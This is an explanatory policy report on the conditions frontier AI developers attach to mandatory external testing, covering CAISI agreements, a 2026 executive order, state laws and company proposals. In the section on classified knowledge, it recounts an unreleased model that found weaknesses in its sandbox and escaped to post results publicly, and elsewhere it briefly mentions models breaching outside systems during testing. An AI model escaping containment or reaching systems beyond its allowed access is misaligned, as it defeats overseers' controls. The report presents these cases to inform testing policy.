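# The conditions frontier AI developers attach to accepting external testing of their models

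## What external testing involves and what the law now requires

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a few others. External testing is any examination of such a model or its developer's safeguards by people the developer does not employ. The testers may work for a government office, an auditing firm or a research group, and they mostly look for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon.

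In the United States, nearly all of this testing is voluntary. Legislators have tried since 2024 to make it mandatory, and developers have since moved, at different speeds, from opposing such laws toward accepting them on terms. A testing mandate is a law that requires developers to submit models to external testing. A condition is a term that a mandate must meet before a developer will support or accept it. The conditions concern who may test, what testers may see and publish, whether they can stop a release, which models must be tested and by what deadline, whether federal law overrides state law, and what legal protection the developer gets in return. These conditions matter because a law can require a company to open its models to outsiders without affecting which models it releases.

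### Evaluation, audit and approval

People use the word "testing" for activities that cost a developer very different things.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do and does not assess the company that developed it. For example, an evaluator might give a series of laboratory problems to a version of the model that no longer refuses dangerous requests, then judge whether its answers would bring an amateur closer to making a working pathogen.

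An audit checks whether a developer did what its own safety policy or the law requires. If a developer promises in its policy that a specialist team will test every new model for hacking ability before release, the auditor reads the records, interviews the team and reports whether the tests took place, but may never use the model itself. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would require large developers to hire an auditor every year to report whether they have "substantially complied" with their own published safety framework. This kind of audit doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, so a developer with a lax policy can pass while selling a dangerous one.

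Approval for release is permission a developer must get before offering a model to the public. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, described something close to it in the spring of 2026, when he said the administration was studying an order under which models with serious security implications would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". His remark appears in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The order President Trump eventually signed does not require such approval.

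An evaluation takes staff time and requires the developer to reveal some confidential information, an audit exposes the developer's conduct, and an approval requirement takes away its control over whether and when a product ships. A company can therefore welcome evaluations, negotiate over audits and refuse approval, and still truthfully say that it supports external testing. The policy literature adds to the confusion. CSIS, for example, treats "third-party evaluations" and "third-party auditing" as a single item when it compares state bills, although a developer might find one much easier to accept than the other.

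### The choices inside a testing mandate

A legislature that wants to require testing has to settle seven matters, and a developer can attach a condition to any of them.

1. Which models does the duty cover? The law can draw its line by the computing power that went into training, by the developer's revenue or spending, or by what the model can do.
2. Who does the testing? The candidates are a government office, a private body with a government licence, and an auditor whom the developer picks for itself.
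3. What access does the tester get? Somebody who can use only the finished product meets a model that refuses dangerous requests. Somebody with a version whose safeguards the developer has removed learns what a thief, or a user skilled at getting round refusals, could extract from it.
4. What is the deadline? The law must fix when testing starts and whether the developer may go ahead if the tester has not finished.
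5. Who learns the result? It may stay with the developer, go to a government department or reach the public.
6. What follows from a bad result? The possibilities run from nothing at all, through fines, to an order that keeps the model off the market.
7. Which other laws still apply? A federal mandate may sit on top of state rules or sweep them away, and it may leave the developer open to lawsuits or shield it from them.

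The value of each choice depends on the others. A skilled tester with full access achieves little if the law exempts the model, or if nobody outside the company learns what the tester found. A company can also easily strengthen one of these choices in public while weakening another in the small print.

A testing mandate is effective if it provides both detection and consequence. Testers must be likely to discover when a developer has a model too dangerous to release, and that discovery must give the developer a strong reason to hold the model back. If either is missing, the developer may still release the model. This standard allows for tests that sometimes miss a dangerous model, and it doesn't require a government veto. A large fine, the prospect of losing a lawsuit, or a published finding that would drive away customers might be enough. Whether such pressures would outweigh the profits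 from a leading model is an open question, and much of the dispute over conditions depends on the answer.

The test for each condition is whether it makes discovery less likely, for instance by narrowing what testers can see, or weakens what follows from discovery. A legislature gives up little by conceding a condition that does neither.

### CAISI and the voluntary agreements

The main government tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it and turned it toward standards and national security. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though CAISI remains the familiar abbreviation.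 The latest change was probably due to a 29 September directive on federal agencies' vocabulary, which The News International's *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (2026) describes.

OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the office since 2024. Their partnerships continue under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements between the office and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. This brought the number of large US developers working with the office to five, not including Meta.

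Under the agreements, CAISI evaluates models before their release and may continue to study them afterwards. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the work can move into classified settings when necessary. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. This is a substantial record for an arrangement that no law requires, and the access to models without their safeguards is as good as many statutes would secure.

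The agreements are weak when a developer does not want to cooperate. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* points out that the companies can withdraw at any time, and that CAISI can neither demand a model nor delay its release. A developer that found something alarming in its own system could lawfully withhold the system from CAISI and still sell it. Testing under the agreements can therefore detect dangers only while developers are willing to cooperate, and those developers are the most likely to have dealt with the dangers themselves.

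A company that withdrew from its agreement would invite legislation. The Next Web treats that prospect as CAISI's real leverage, but concedes that the threat is less believable under an administration that has said it prefers light regulation. NIST credits the agreements with driving voluntary product improvements, which is plausible, but its announcement gives no example of a finding that delayed a release.

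CAISI's position is also uncertain. No statute establishes it, though a House committee voted in June 2026 for a bill that would, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Its director, Chris Fall, took over after the White House reportedly pushed out his predecessor, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. In November an Associated Press story, carried in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), reported that a White House office had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. Answering to the president's staff may make it harder for CAISI to deliver findings they don't want.

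### The executive order of June 2026

The federal government added another voluntary channel on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help, prompted the order. Anthropic restricted the model's release in April, and the White House began to consider whether the government should examine such models before anyone else could use them.

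*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, gives the leading role to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. They must consult several other bodies, including the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent. Within 60 days, the three lead agencies were to create a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber operations, and the NSA's director would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies were also to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could find out whether its model counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licensing,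 preclearance or permitting requirement.

The order's phrase "up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the terms. The period comes before the model goes to "other trusted partners", whereas Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) summarised it as 30 days of access before the public. The order's text is slightly more generous to the government, because partners may have the model for weeks before the public does. A model is "covered" only on the basis of its skill in cyber operations. One with mediocre hacking skills but worrying capabilities in biology would fall outside the order, and government testers would test it only if its developer took it to CAISI.

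An earlier draft of the order gave the government up to 90 days of access, and Trump put off signing it in May amid industry complaints about overregulation. Politico called the shorter 30-day period the industry's latest victory over heavier federal oversight, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). It may have been a victory, but only the length of access changed. The leaked draft in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* was also voluntary, so developers could have refused access under either version. Officials completed the resulting framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

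Despite the disclaimer about licensing, the government can still restrict access to a model. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, it used export controls to cut off everyone but US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. That power does not come from the order, and the government can use it without first requiring an external test.

### State laws and the FRONTIER Act

Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to let outsiders test their models. The states have gone further, though with milder laws than California's S.B. 1047. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, among many other things, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong industry resistance. The laws passed since then define the danger in similar terms, roughly as an incident that kills 50 people or does a billion dollars of damage,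 and mainly require developers to write and publish their plans for preventing one.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, S.B. 53, became law in September 2025. CSIS reads it as covering developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue and models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and disclose whether they used outside testers, but the law does not require outside testing. Ziosi (2026) explains the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study: companies hold most of the expertise, so they design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. In November 2026, California was still working out how to check them.

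New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has the same revenue and computing thresholds as California's law and, like it, requires only disclosure about outside testing. The first version of RAISE required developers to use outside evaluators, but legislators removed that requirement in the face of fierce opposition. California's original bill had no such requirement; legislators added one in July 2025 and removed it before the final text.

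Illinois's S.B. 315, which CSIS lists as recently approved in June 2026, resembles the other two laws but requires an outside audit. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would do the same, but was not close to a final vote by the summer. The EU's AI Act lets developers choose between internal and external evaluation. A voluntary code of practice under the Act calls for outside evaluators, but exempts developers whose model resembles one already accepted as safe or who cannot find qualified experts.

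The FRONTIER Act is the most ambitious federal proposal. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its duties grow with the size of the company. Any developer whose model passes 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new model. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also undergo the yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department that judges whether the company's precautions are good enough. The Secretary of Commerce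 could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in the fields it covers, including auditing.

Of all these texts, only the FRONTIER Act combines mandatory outside scrutiny with an express power to block a release, so it comes closest to providing a way both to detect problems and to act on them. Audits would be annual, and the IVO would report at least every six months, with extra reports when new information undermines an earlier conclusion. But the bill does not require a release to wait for a report, so a developer could train and launch a model between reports.

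The bill is unlikely to pass in its present form. In late August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had yet reached the House floor. Any bill that the 119th Congress has not passed when it ends in early January 2027 dies, and its sponsors must start again.

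## Which developers accept required testing, and how their positions changed

AI developers have changed their public positions on required testing considerably since 2024. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each now written that the law should require outside testing, either immediately or after a trial period. Meta has agreed only to audits that it arranges itself. The evidence for xAI's position is limited to a few remarks by its founder, Elon Musk. Microsoft and Amazon have said little about whether testing should be compulsory.

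### Positions in 2024 and 2025

Developers disagreed over California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. OpenAI opposed it, partly because it believed third-party evaluations and incident reporting would slow innovation and put American firms at a disadvantage. Google DeepMind said the bill would burden developers and split regulation between states. Meta objected most to risk assessments before release and to licensing. Anthropic initially objected and helped reshape the bill. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then gave it cautious support, judging that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. Elon Musk supported it in a post on X.

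The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collected these positions and those of the following year.

| Developer | S.B. 1047 (2024) | S.B. 53 (2025) | New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Federal law overriding state law (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public position | None recorded | In favour |
| Anthropic | Cautious support after changes | Endorsed | None recorded | Opposed |
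| Google DeepMind | Opposed | Opposed through a trade group | Opposed through a trade group | Wanted federal leadership |
| Meta | Opposed | No public position | Opposed through several groups | In favour |
| xAI | Musk in favour | No public position | No public position | No public position |

Most of the argument in 2025 was about whether the states or the federal government should regulate. In March, when companies advised the White House on its planned AI Action Plan, Google asked for federal leadership on copyright, export controls and development standards, and warned that state rules could hold back innovation. Anthropic opposed federal efforts to override state law, but when it endorsed S.B. 53 it wrote that it would rather have one federal approach than a patchwork of state laws.

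The table mixes companies' own statements with lobbying by trade groups that represent them. Anthropic's endorsement of S.B. 53 is a published statement that legislators can hold the company to. Google's opposition to the same bill came through TechNet, a trade group, which complained that the bill was too broad and that its disclosures might expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. Because TechNet speaks for many members, Google could disown any part of that complaint. Meta left its case against the RAISE Act to Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Such lobbying is decent evidence of what a company would resist. But trade groups seldom say on what terms their members would drop an objection, so it is a poor guide to what the company would accept.

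### The proposals of June and July 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed Trump's executive order when he signed it on 2 June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The order is voluntary, so welcoming it committed them to little. OpenAI published its own policy blueprint the same day. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said that safety frameworks should come from "democratic institutions", which allowed for legislation but stopped short of requesting it.

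On 10 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for required testing in an essay published alongside the company's Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for federal law. He wrote that transparency laws were no longer enough, although Anthropic had endorsed California's nine months earlier. He wanted the order's voluntary testing made compulsory and extended to biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research as well as hacking. He also wanted the government to be able to stop or reverse the release of a model that failed. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, judged that the company's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

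Two days after the essay appeared, the government used export controls against Anthropic's own Mythos and Fable models. The company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public in early July, after testing and talks with the Commerce Department.

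Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July. The body would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, the same figure as in Trump's order. Later, a model would have to pass the body's tests before anyone could offer it in the US market.

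Hassabis's plan would move from voluntary to compulsory testing only once the tests had been "shown to be effective and robust". He gives no date for this and doesn't say who would decide when it had happened, so a developer that wanted testing to stay voluntary could dispute the quality of the tests for years. Hassabis doesn't seem to want such a delay. He told Axios, for *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, that he hoped to see the body working before the end of 2026. But a legislature that adopted his plan would need to set a date for the move to compulsory testing.

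Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Musk all praised the plan, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent" and wrote that everyone at the frontier now agrees that third parties should test AI systems and that the results should inform policy.

Clark didn't mention compulsion, which makes the sentence easy to agree with. Leaders can praise a plan that starts with voluntary reviews without accepting the required ones, and those who praised this plan want different institutions. Amodei wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block releases from its first day. Altman, writing in the Financial Times, proposed an international forum under American leadership, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies. By mid-July all three men had written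 that outsiders should examine frontier models before public release, but they disagreed about who should have final authority.

### OpenAI's September proposal and its president's money

OpenAI went further in early September, when Lehane called on Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned, as The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reported. The rules would apply to both OpenAI and its competitors. They would include common methods for independent assessment and required pre-release evaluations of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).

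OpenAI also backed four California bills, two of which Newsom had signed the day before. One would set up a framework for independent safety assessments and another would create standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. In 2024 the company had cited third-party evaluations as one reason for opposing a California bill, which makes this the clearest reversal on outside testing by any developer.

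OpenAI's position is less clear because its president, Greg Brockman, has put his own money into Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that campaigns against state AI rules. The founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also back the group, which pledged $5 million in the race for governor of Florida. OpenAI said nothing about the criminal sanctions for AI companies that Florida's attorney general proposed in the same week as OpenAI's own proposal. Those sanctions include a power to suspend companies from doing business in the state.

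Donations by Brockman, OpenAI's president, don't establish that the company would accept a mandate only if state law were removed. The money is his, and the company has given real support to state bills in California. The Next Web reconciles his donations with that support by suggesting that OpenAI cares more about which state rules exist than about whether there are any. This is an inference, but it fits the facts, including Lehane's separate warning to states to avoid highly technical reviews and national security questions. A legislator would do better to ask the company for its terms on state law than to infer them from Brockman's donations.

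### The White House accord of 29 September

By late September the pressure on the companies had grown. OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Amodei was calling for the whole industry to slow down. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The next day Trump and the industry's leaders met at the White House and signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other signatories as Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

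The accord has four parts, most of which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reproduced word for word. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and for attempts to hack other systems, and to have an internal team make sure that this monitoring works. It is also to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports.

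The company chooses the auditor. The accord gives no government office a say, and it does not define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) pointed out in *Schellman CEO*. An auditor could therefore assess controls it had helped design, or agree not to review the largest risks. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but anyone can check her point against the accord.

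The auditor's task is also narrow: to check that the company's controls operate as intended. Controls designed to do too little can pass that check while the model remains dangerous. Since the accord allows for "an auditor or evaluator", an evaluator might choose to test the model itself, but that goes beyond the job the accord describes.

A company that breaks its promise faces no stated penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had not said how it would enforce it. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of the models, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public about their own practices. The auditor may make it somewhat more likely that a company's directors hear about a dangerous model,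 but the directors decide how to respond.

The signatories have since agreed to deadlines in talks with a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). An auditor may therefore start work a month before the company has finished writing the standards it will be checked against. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, and the commitments are still voluntary.

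Every signatory to the accord has agreed that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." But the steps are audits by a firm the company chooses. A law that faithfully codified them would require developers to do what they have already promised and would not require anyone to test a model.

### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

The accord and Zuckerberg's comments about it in September are the best available evidence of Meta's position. He told reporters afterwards that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. He also spoke of several layers of auditing and the need for public confidence, as Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported. Neither remark commits Meta to accepting a legal requirement. Axios heard in July that Zuckerberg was working on a memo of his own. Meta had opposed S.B. 1047 two years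 earlier over assessments before release, and it was not among the five developers working with CAISI in May.

xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed in May to let CAISI test its models. Its wider views are Musk's. He supported S.B. 1047 when most of his competitors were fighting it, and he praised the Hassabis plan and signed the accord. In between, the company took no public position on S.B. 53, the RAISE Act or federal preemption. Musk has stated no conditions on a testing mandate in any of this, which could mean that he has none or that nobody has yet pressed him for them.

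Microsoft also has a testing agreement with CAISI, and Nadella has praised Hassabis, but the company did not sign the White House accord. In November it joined OpenAI and Anthropic in the Paris initiative on AI safety and security, whose promise of outside testing applies only "where appropriate", according to The Next Web. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) describes managing AI risks as work that states and companies must share, a position compatible with almost any law.

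Amazon has left less evidence of its position than any other developer. It did not sign the September accord, was not one of the five developers working with CAISI, and was not named by Axios among those who praised the Hassabis plan. This record does not show whether Amazon supports or opposes a testing mandate.

### Why the developers moved

One explanation is that the people running these companies came to think their products were more dangerous, and they had reason to. Mythos had alarmed the government, and in the months before OpenAI's September proposal, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reached or tried to reach outside systems during testing. Hassabis described the cyber risks of 2026 as "warning shots" and told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models that no government controls could have such abilities, along with more serious biological and nuclear ones.

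This explanation is more plausible because Congress and the president were threatening to do so little. Trump opposed federal legislation, and on the day of the accord he promised not to limit AI development. Amodei asked for a law that was stricter than any under serious discussion and would apply to Anthropic's own models, when a company that cared only about avoiding regulation could have kept quiet.

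The other explanation is that the companies expected some form of rules and wanted to write them. Congress was deadlocked, but states were still passing laws, and the executive branch had shown that it could freeze a product overnight without any rules. A published test with a 30-day time limit looks attractive by comparison. Hassabis called the action against Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call" that showed the need for something more durable than improvised orders. The companies had also had some success in shaping federal policy, as the title of Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) suggests.

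Much of what the companies ask for would also change little about how they work. The Next Web observed that a well-resourced developer already does everything on OpenAI's September list, and Rugaber and colleagues noted that signatories were already taking, or had promised to take, some of the steps in the White House accord.

Both explanations can be true of the same company, and the dates do little to distinguish them. Amodei's essay appeared before the government froze Anthropic's models, so the freeze can't have prompted it, and his company had already come to favor S.B. 1047 in 2024. The first explanation fits Anthropic well. Hassabis had been briefing officials and competitors for months before July, so his plan probably also predates the freeze, though perhaps not the alarm over Mythos in April.

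OpenAI's change of position is the hardest to interpret because its call for compulsory rules followed both a serious incident and an encounter with government restrictions, and either could explain it. According to Duball's summary of company emails seen by the New York Times, staff had raised concerns about model security months before the Hugging Face hack, and executives had pressed for faster testing. The emails weaken any claim that OpenAI was always this cautious, but they predate its change of position, so they don't show that the change was insincere.

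For Meta, signing a voluntary accord cost so little that it supports neither explanation.

### The regulatory capture objection

Critics of the proposals worry about regulatory capture, in which regulated companies gain enough influence over the rules to make them serve the companies' interests. Anthropic has faced this accusation more than once, and Axios expected Amodei's essay to revive it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complicated certification process requires, while a startup or an open-source project would have to acquire them. On this view, the leading companies are asking for rules that would make it harder for competitors to enter their market.

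Supporters can answer that the rules would apply only to the most capable models. Hassabis would exempt everything below the frontier, including the work of most startups and universities, and California's law places its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with large revenues. A developer that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it tested. This argument is weaker for open-source developers, because Hassabis would test open frontier models too, and a group that gives its model away has no sales to cover the cost.

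Developers' influence over the tests is a more serious matter. Under Hassabis's plan, the industry would provide most of the money, and frontier developers would at first help design the evaluations. He wants the body to eventually develop its own secret tests, so that developers can't tune their models to questions they already know. He also told Axios that most of its board members should be independent. Until the secret tests exist, though, developers would know a good deal about the tests their models face.

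The government's existing review process has a similar problem. In a letter dated 9 September, a group of policy advocates asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework that his June order had produced (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The Next Web pointed out that only established companies had read it. Keeping a benchmark of hacking ability secret is reasonable because it might help attackers, but there is less reason to stop new companies from reading the procedure.

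These complaints have different consequences for safety. If testing costs keep small competitors out, they harm competition, but testers may still catch a dangerous model. If the leading developers shape the tests, a dangerous model may pass. Legislators can reduce the harm to competition with exemptions and subsidies. They need testers whose funding and expertise do not come from the companies they examine to guard against developers' influence on the tests.

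## Whether only government may test, or private auditors too

A government office seems the natural tester to anyone worried about developers' influence, because taxpayers fund it and no company can fire it. OpenAI also argues that the federal government should be in charge because the most serious tests depend on secrets that only the federal government holds. OpenAI's proposals still give private firms a good deal of the work, although its argument, taken to the extreme, would exclude both states and private firms from such tests.

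### The argument from classified knowledge

Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states should not manage major national security risks or conduct "highly technical reviews that are better handled by federal experts". Lehane argued that those experts have the resources and skill, can use classified systems and can work closely with OpenAI's teams. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had made a similar claim about private firms in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for a federal law. The blueprint lists federal government capabilities that "no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence, secure computing facilities, and expertise in defending against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

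Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The gravest dangers from frontier models are threats to national security, such as cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction.
2. Nobody can test properly for those dangers without classified knowledge.
3. Only the federal government has that knowledge.
4. Therefore only the federal government should run the tests.

Lehane drew the conclusion only against the states. But if the premises hold, they count just as much against a private laboratory.

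How much classified knowledge a tester needs depends on the danger being tested for. The need is clearest for nuclear weapons. American law keeps their designs secret, so a tester without a security clearance may be unable to tell whether a model's answer is right.

Biological weapons are a mixed case. An experienced virologist can judge from published science whether a model is guiding an amateur through the steps of growing a pathogen. Intelligence about what hostile groups have tried, and where they got stuck, would improve the test by showing which of the model's answers matter most, but the test is worth running without it.

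Much the same is true of cyberattacks. A tester can put a model on an isolated network with copies of ordinary software and count the security holes it finds. Anthropic recognised the danger of Mythos before the White House had decided whether the government should examine such models. However, officials know things that outsiders don't, such as how well military networks would withstand an attack and which flaws foreign intelligence services already exploit.

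Testing for loss of control, in which a model escapes its developer's restraints, requires hardly any government secrets. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) describes a case from OpenAI's internal testing, in which the company ran an unreleased model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with no access to the wider internet. The model's instructions included posting its results to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox, then used them to get out and post the results. OpenAI paused deployment and built new safeguards. To catch behaviour like this, a tester needs the model, a realistic task and a full record of what the model did. The developer can supply all three, and the tester doesn't need a security clearance to get them.

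OpenAI's blueprint is also hard to reconcile with the claim that proper testing requires classified knowledge. Under the blueprint, companies would evaluate their own models for cyber and CBRN dangers, and their staff would not have to see classified intelligence first. If tests were worthless without classified knowledge, the companies' own results would be too.

The government can also share its secrets with private testers. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out that RAND, a nonprofit research institute, has built up the capacity for classified research over decades. They propose that a small group with clearances inside the intelligence agencies use the agencies' knowledge of threats to improve tests that others write. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

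Some federal testers may lack access to classified information. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks policymakers to obtain classified computing for CAISI, perhaps from commercial providers, and to direct the national security agencies to lend it staff and data. CAISI can already do some work in classified settings, but OpenAI probably would not ask for this if the office's access were assured.

The argument does support a narrower rule that only people with security clearances may run tests that use classified material. A legislature could accept that condition with little harm. Forbidding everyone else to test would do far more harm, because it would remove outside scrutiny of dangers that outsiders can assess well.

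The argument is stronger against the states because they have no intelligence agencies and would struggle to recruit specialists. But the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois don't have state officials test models, and Lehane counts independent audits among the core elements states should adopt. The warning is therefore about what states might do later.

### Three kinds of tester in OpenAI's blueprint

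OpenAI would divide the work between CAISI and two groups of private firms. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release, once it has the expertise and capacity, which depend on a budget Congress has yet to settle. It would also judge whether the safeguards work and recommend improvements.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, private organisations certified by CAISI would carry out periodic technical assessments, whether or not a release was coming. OpenAI wants them to look first at the models that companies use internally, at security and monitoring, and at progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of further AI. The blueprint calls recursive self-improvement "potentially the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade". CAISI would supply the methods and receive the findings.

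Each large developer would also hire an independent firm every year to audit its compliance with frontier safety requirements, including its own safety framework. Developers could still show their models to other outside testers before or during CAISI's review. The blueprint's rationale is that good evaluation requires "multiple sources of expertise rather than a single institutional gatekeeper".

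OpenAI's condition is that the federal government lead the testing and set the standards for it. This is reasonable and leaves plenty of room for private testers. The blueprint does less to protect their independence. The developer would hire its own auditor, and OpenAI doesn't say who would choose or pay the certified assessors. Grants from CAISI could help new assessment organisations get started, but they wouldn't stop a company from picking the most lenient one.

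### Anthropic's independent evaluators

Anthropic (2026) instead proposes starting with private evaluators and adding a government tester later. Each covered developer would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. The evaluator would go well beyond a compliance audit by examining the models and their safeguards, then giving its own assessment of the risks from biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control and automated research.

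Anthropic concedes that a mature supply of such evaluators doesn't exist yet. It also expects some developers to go "evaluator shopping", looking for whoever will ask the least of them. Its main remedy is for government agencies to rate evaluators on criteria such as how rigorously they reason in public. Highly rated evaluators could be assigned to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. To keep evaluators financially independent, the government could pay them, or developers could pay into a common fund. Anthropic also suggests a licensing system and a waiting period before people move between jobs.

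Most of these protections are optional. Anthropic would require the evaluator to have no financial interest in the developer and to certify its independence, but it only suggests that governments consider licensing, random assignment and a common fund. A legislature could leave out all three and still claim to have followed the framework. Each developer would then choose its evaluator and most likely pay it, so even an evaluator that owned no shares in the developer could want to be hired again.

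Anthropic hopes that a government agency will eventually be able to do all the testing, and might "supplement or even substitute for" the private evaluators. Both Anthropic and OpenAI want public and private testers, and they differ mainly over which should do most of the testing in the early years.

### The Illinois and California laws

Illinois will require developers to undergo annual private audits beginning on 1 January 2028, under S.B. 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley (2026), a law firm that advises technology companies, explains that the developer retains the auditor, who must have appropriate expertise and be free of specified conflicts of interest. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assesses its internal controls and recommends improvements.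 Cooley describes the audit as covering the whole act, whereas DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, quotes a clause that covers only the section on safety frameworks. On either reading, the auditor checks the company's conduct and need not test a model.

Cooley also warns developers that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators or evidence in a lawsuit. Developers therefore have a strong reason to prefer an auditor who finds little, and the Illinois law lets them choose the auditor.

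On 9 September, California Governor Newsom signed the two bills on private testers that OpenAI backed. S.B. 813 sets up a system for designating IVOs, and A.B. 1405 regulates AI auditors. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that OpenAI would still prefer a federal requirement for technical assessments, because standards for security and access to sensitive information would then be consistent. Until Congress acts, California could help write the rules.

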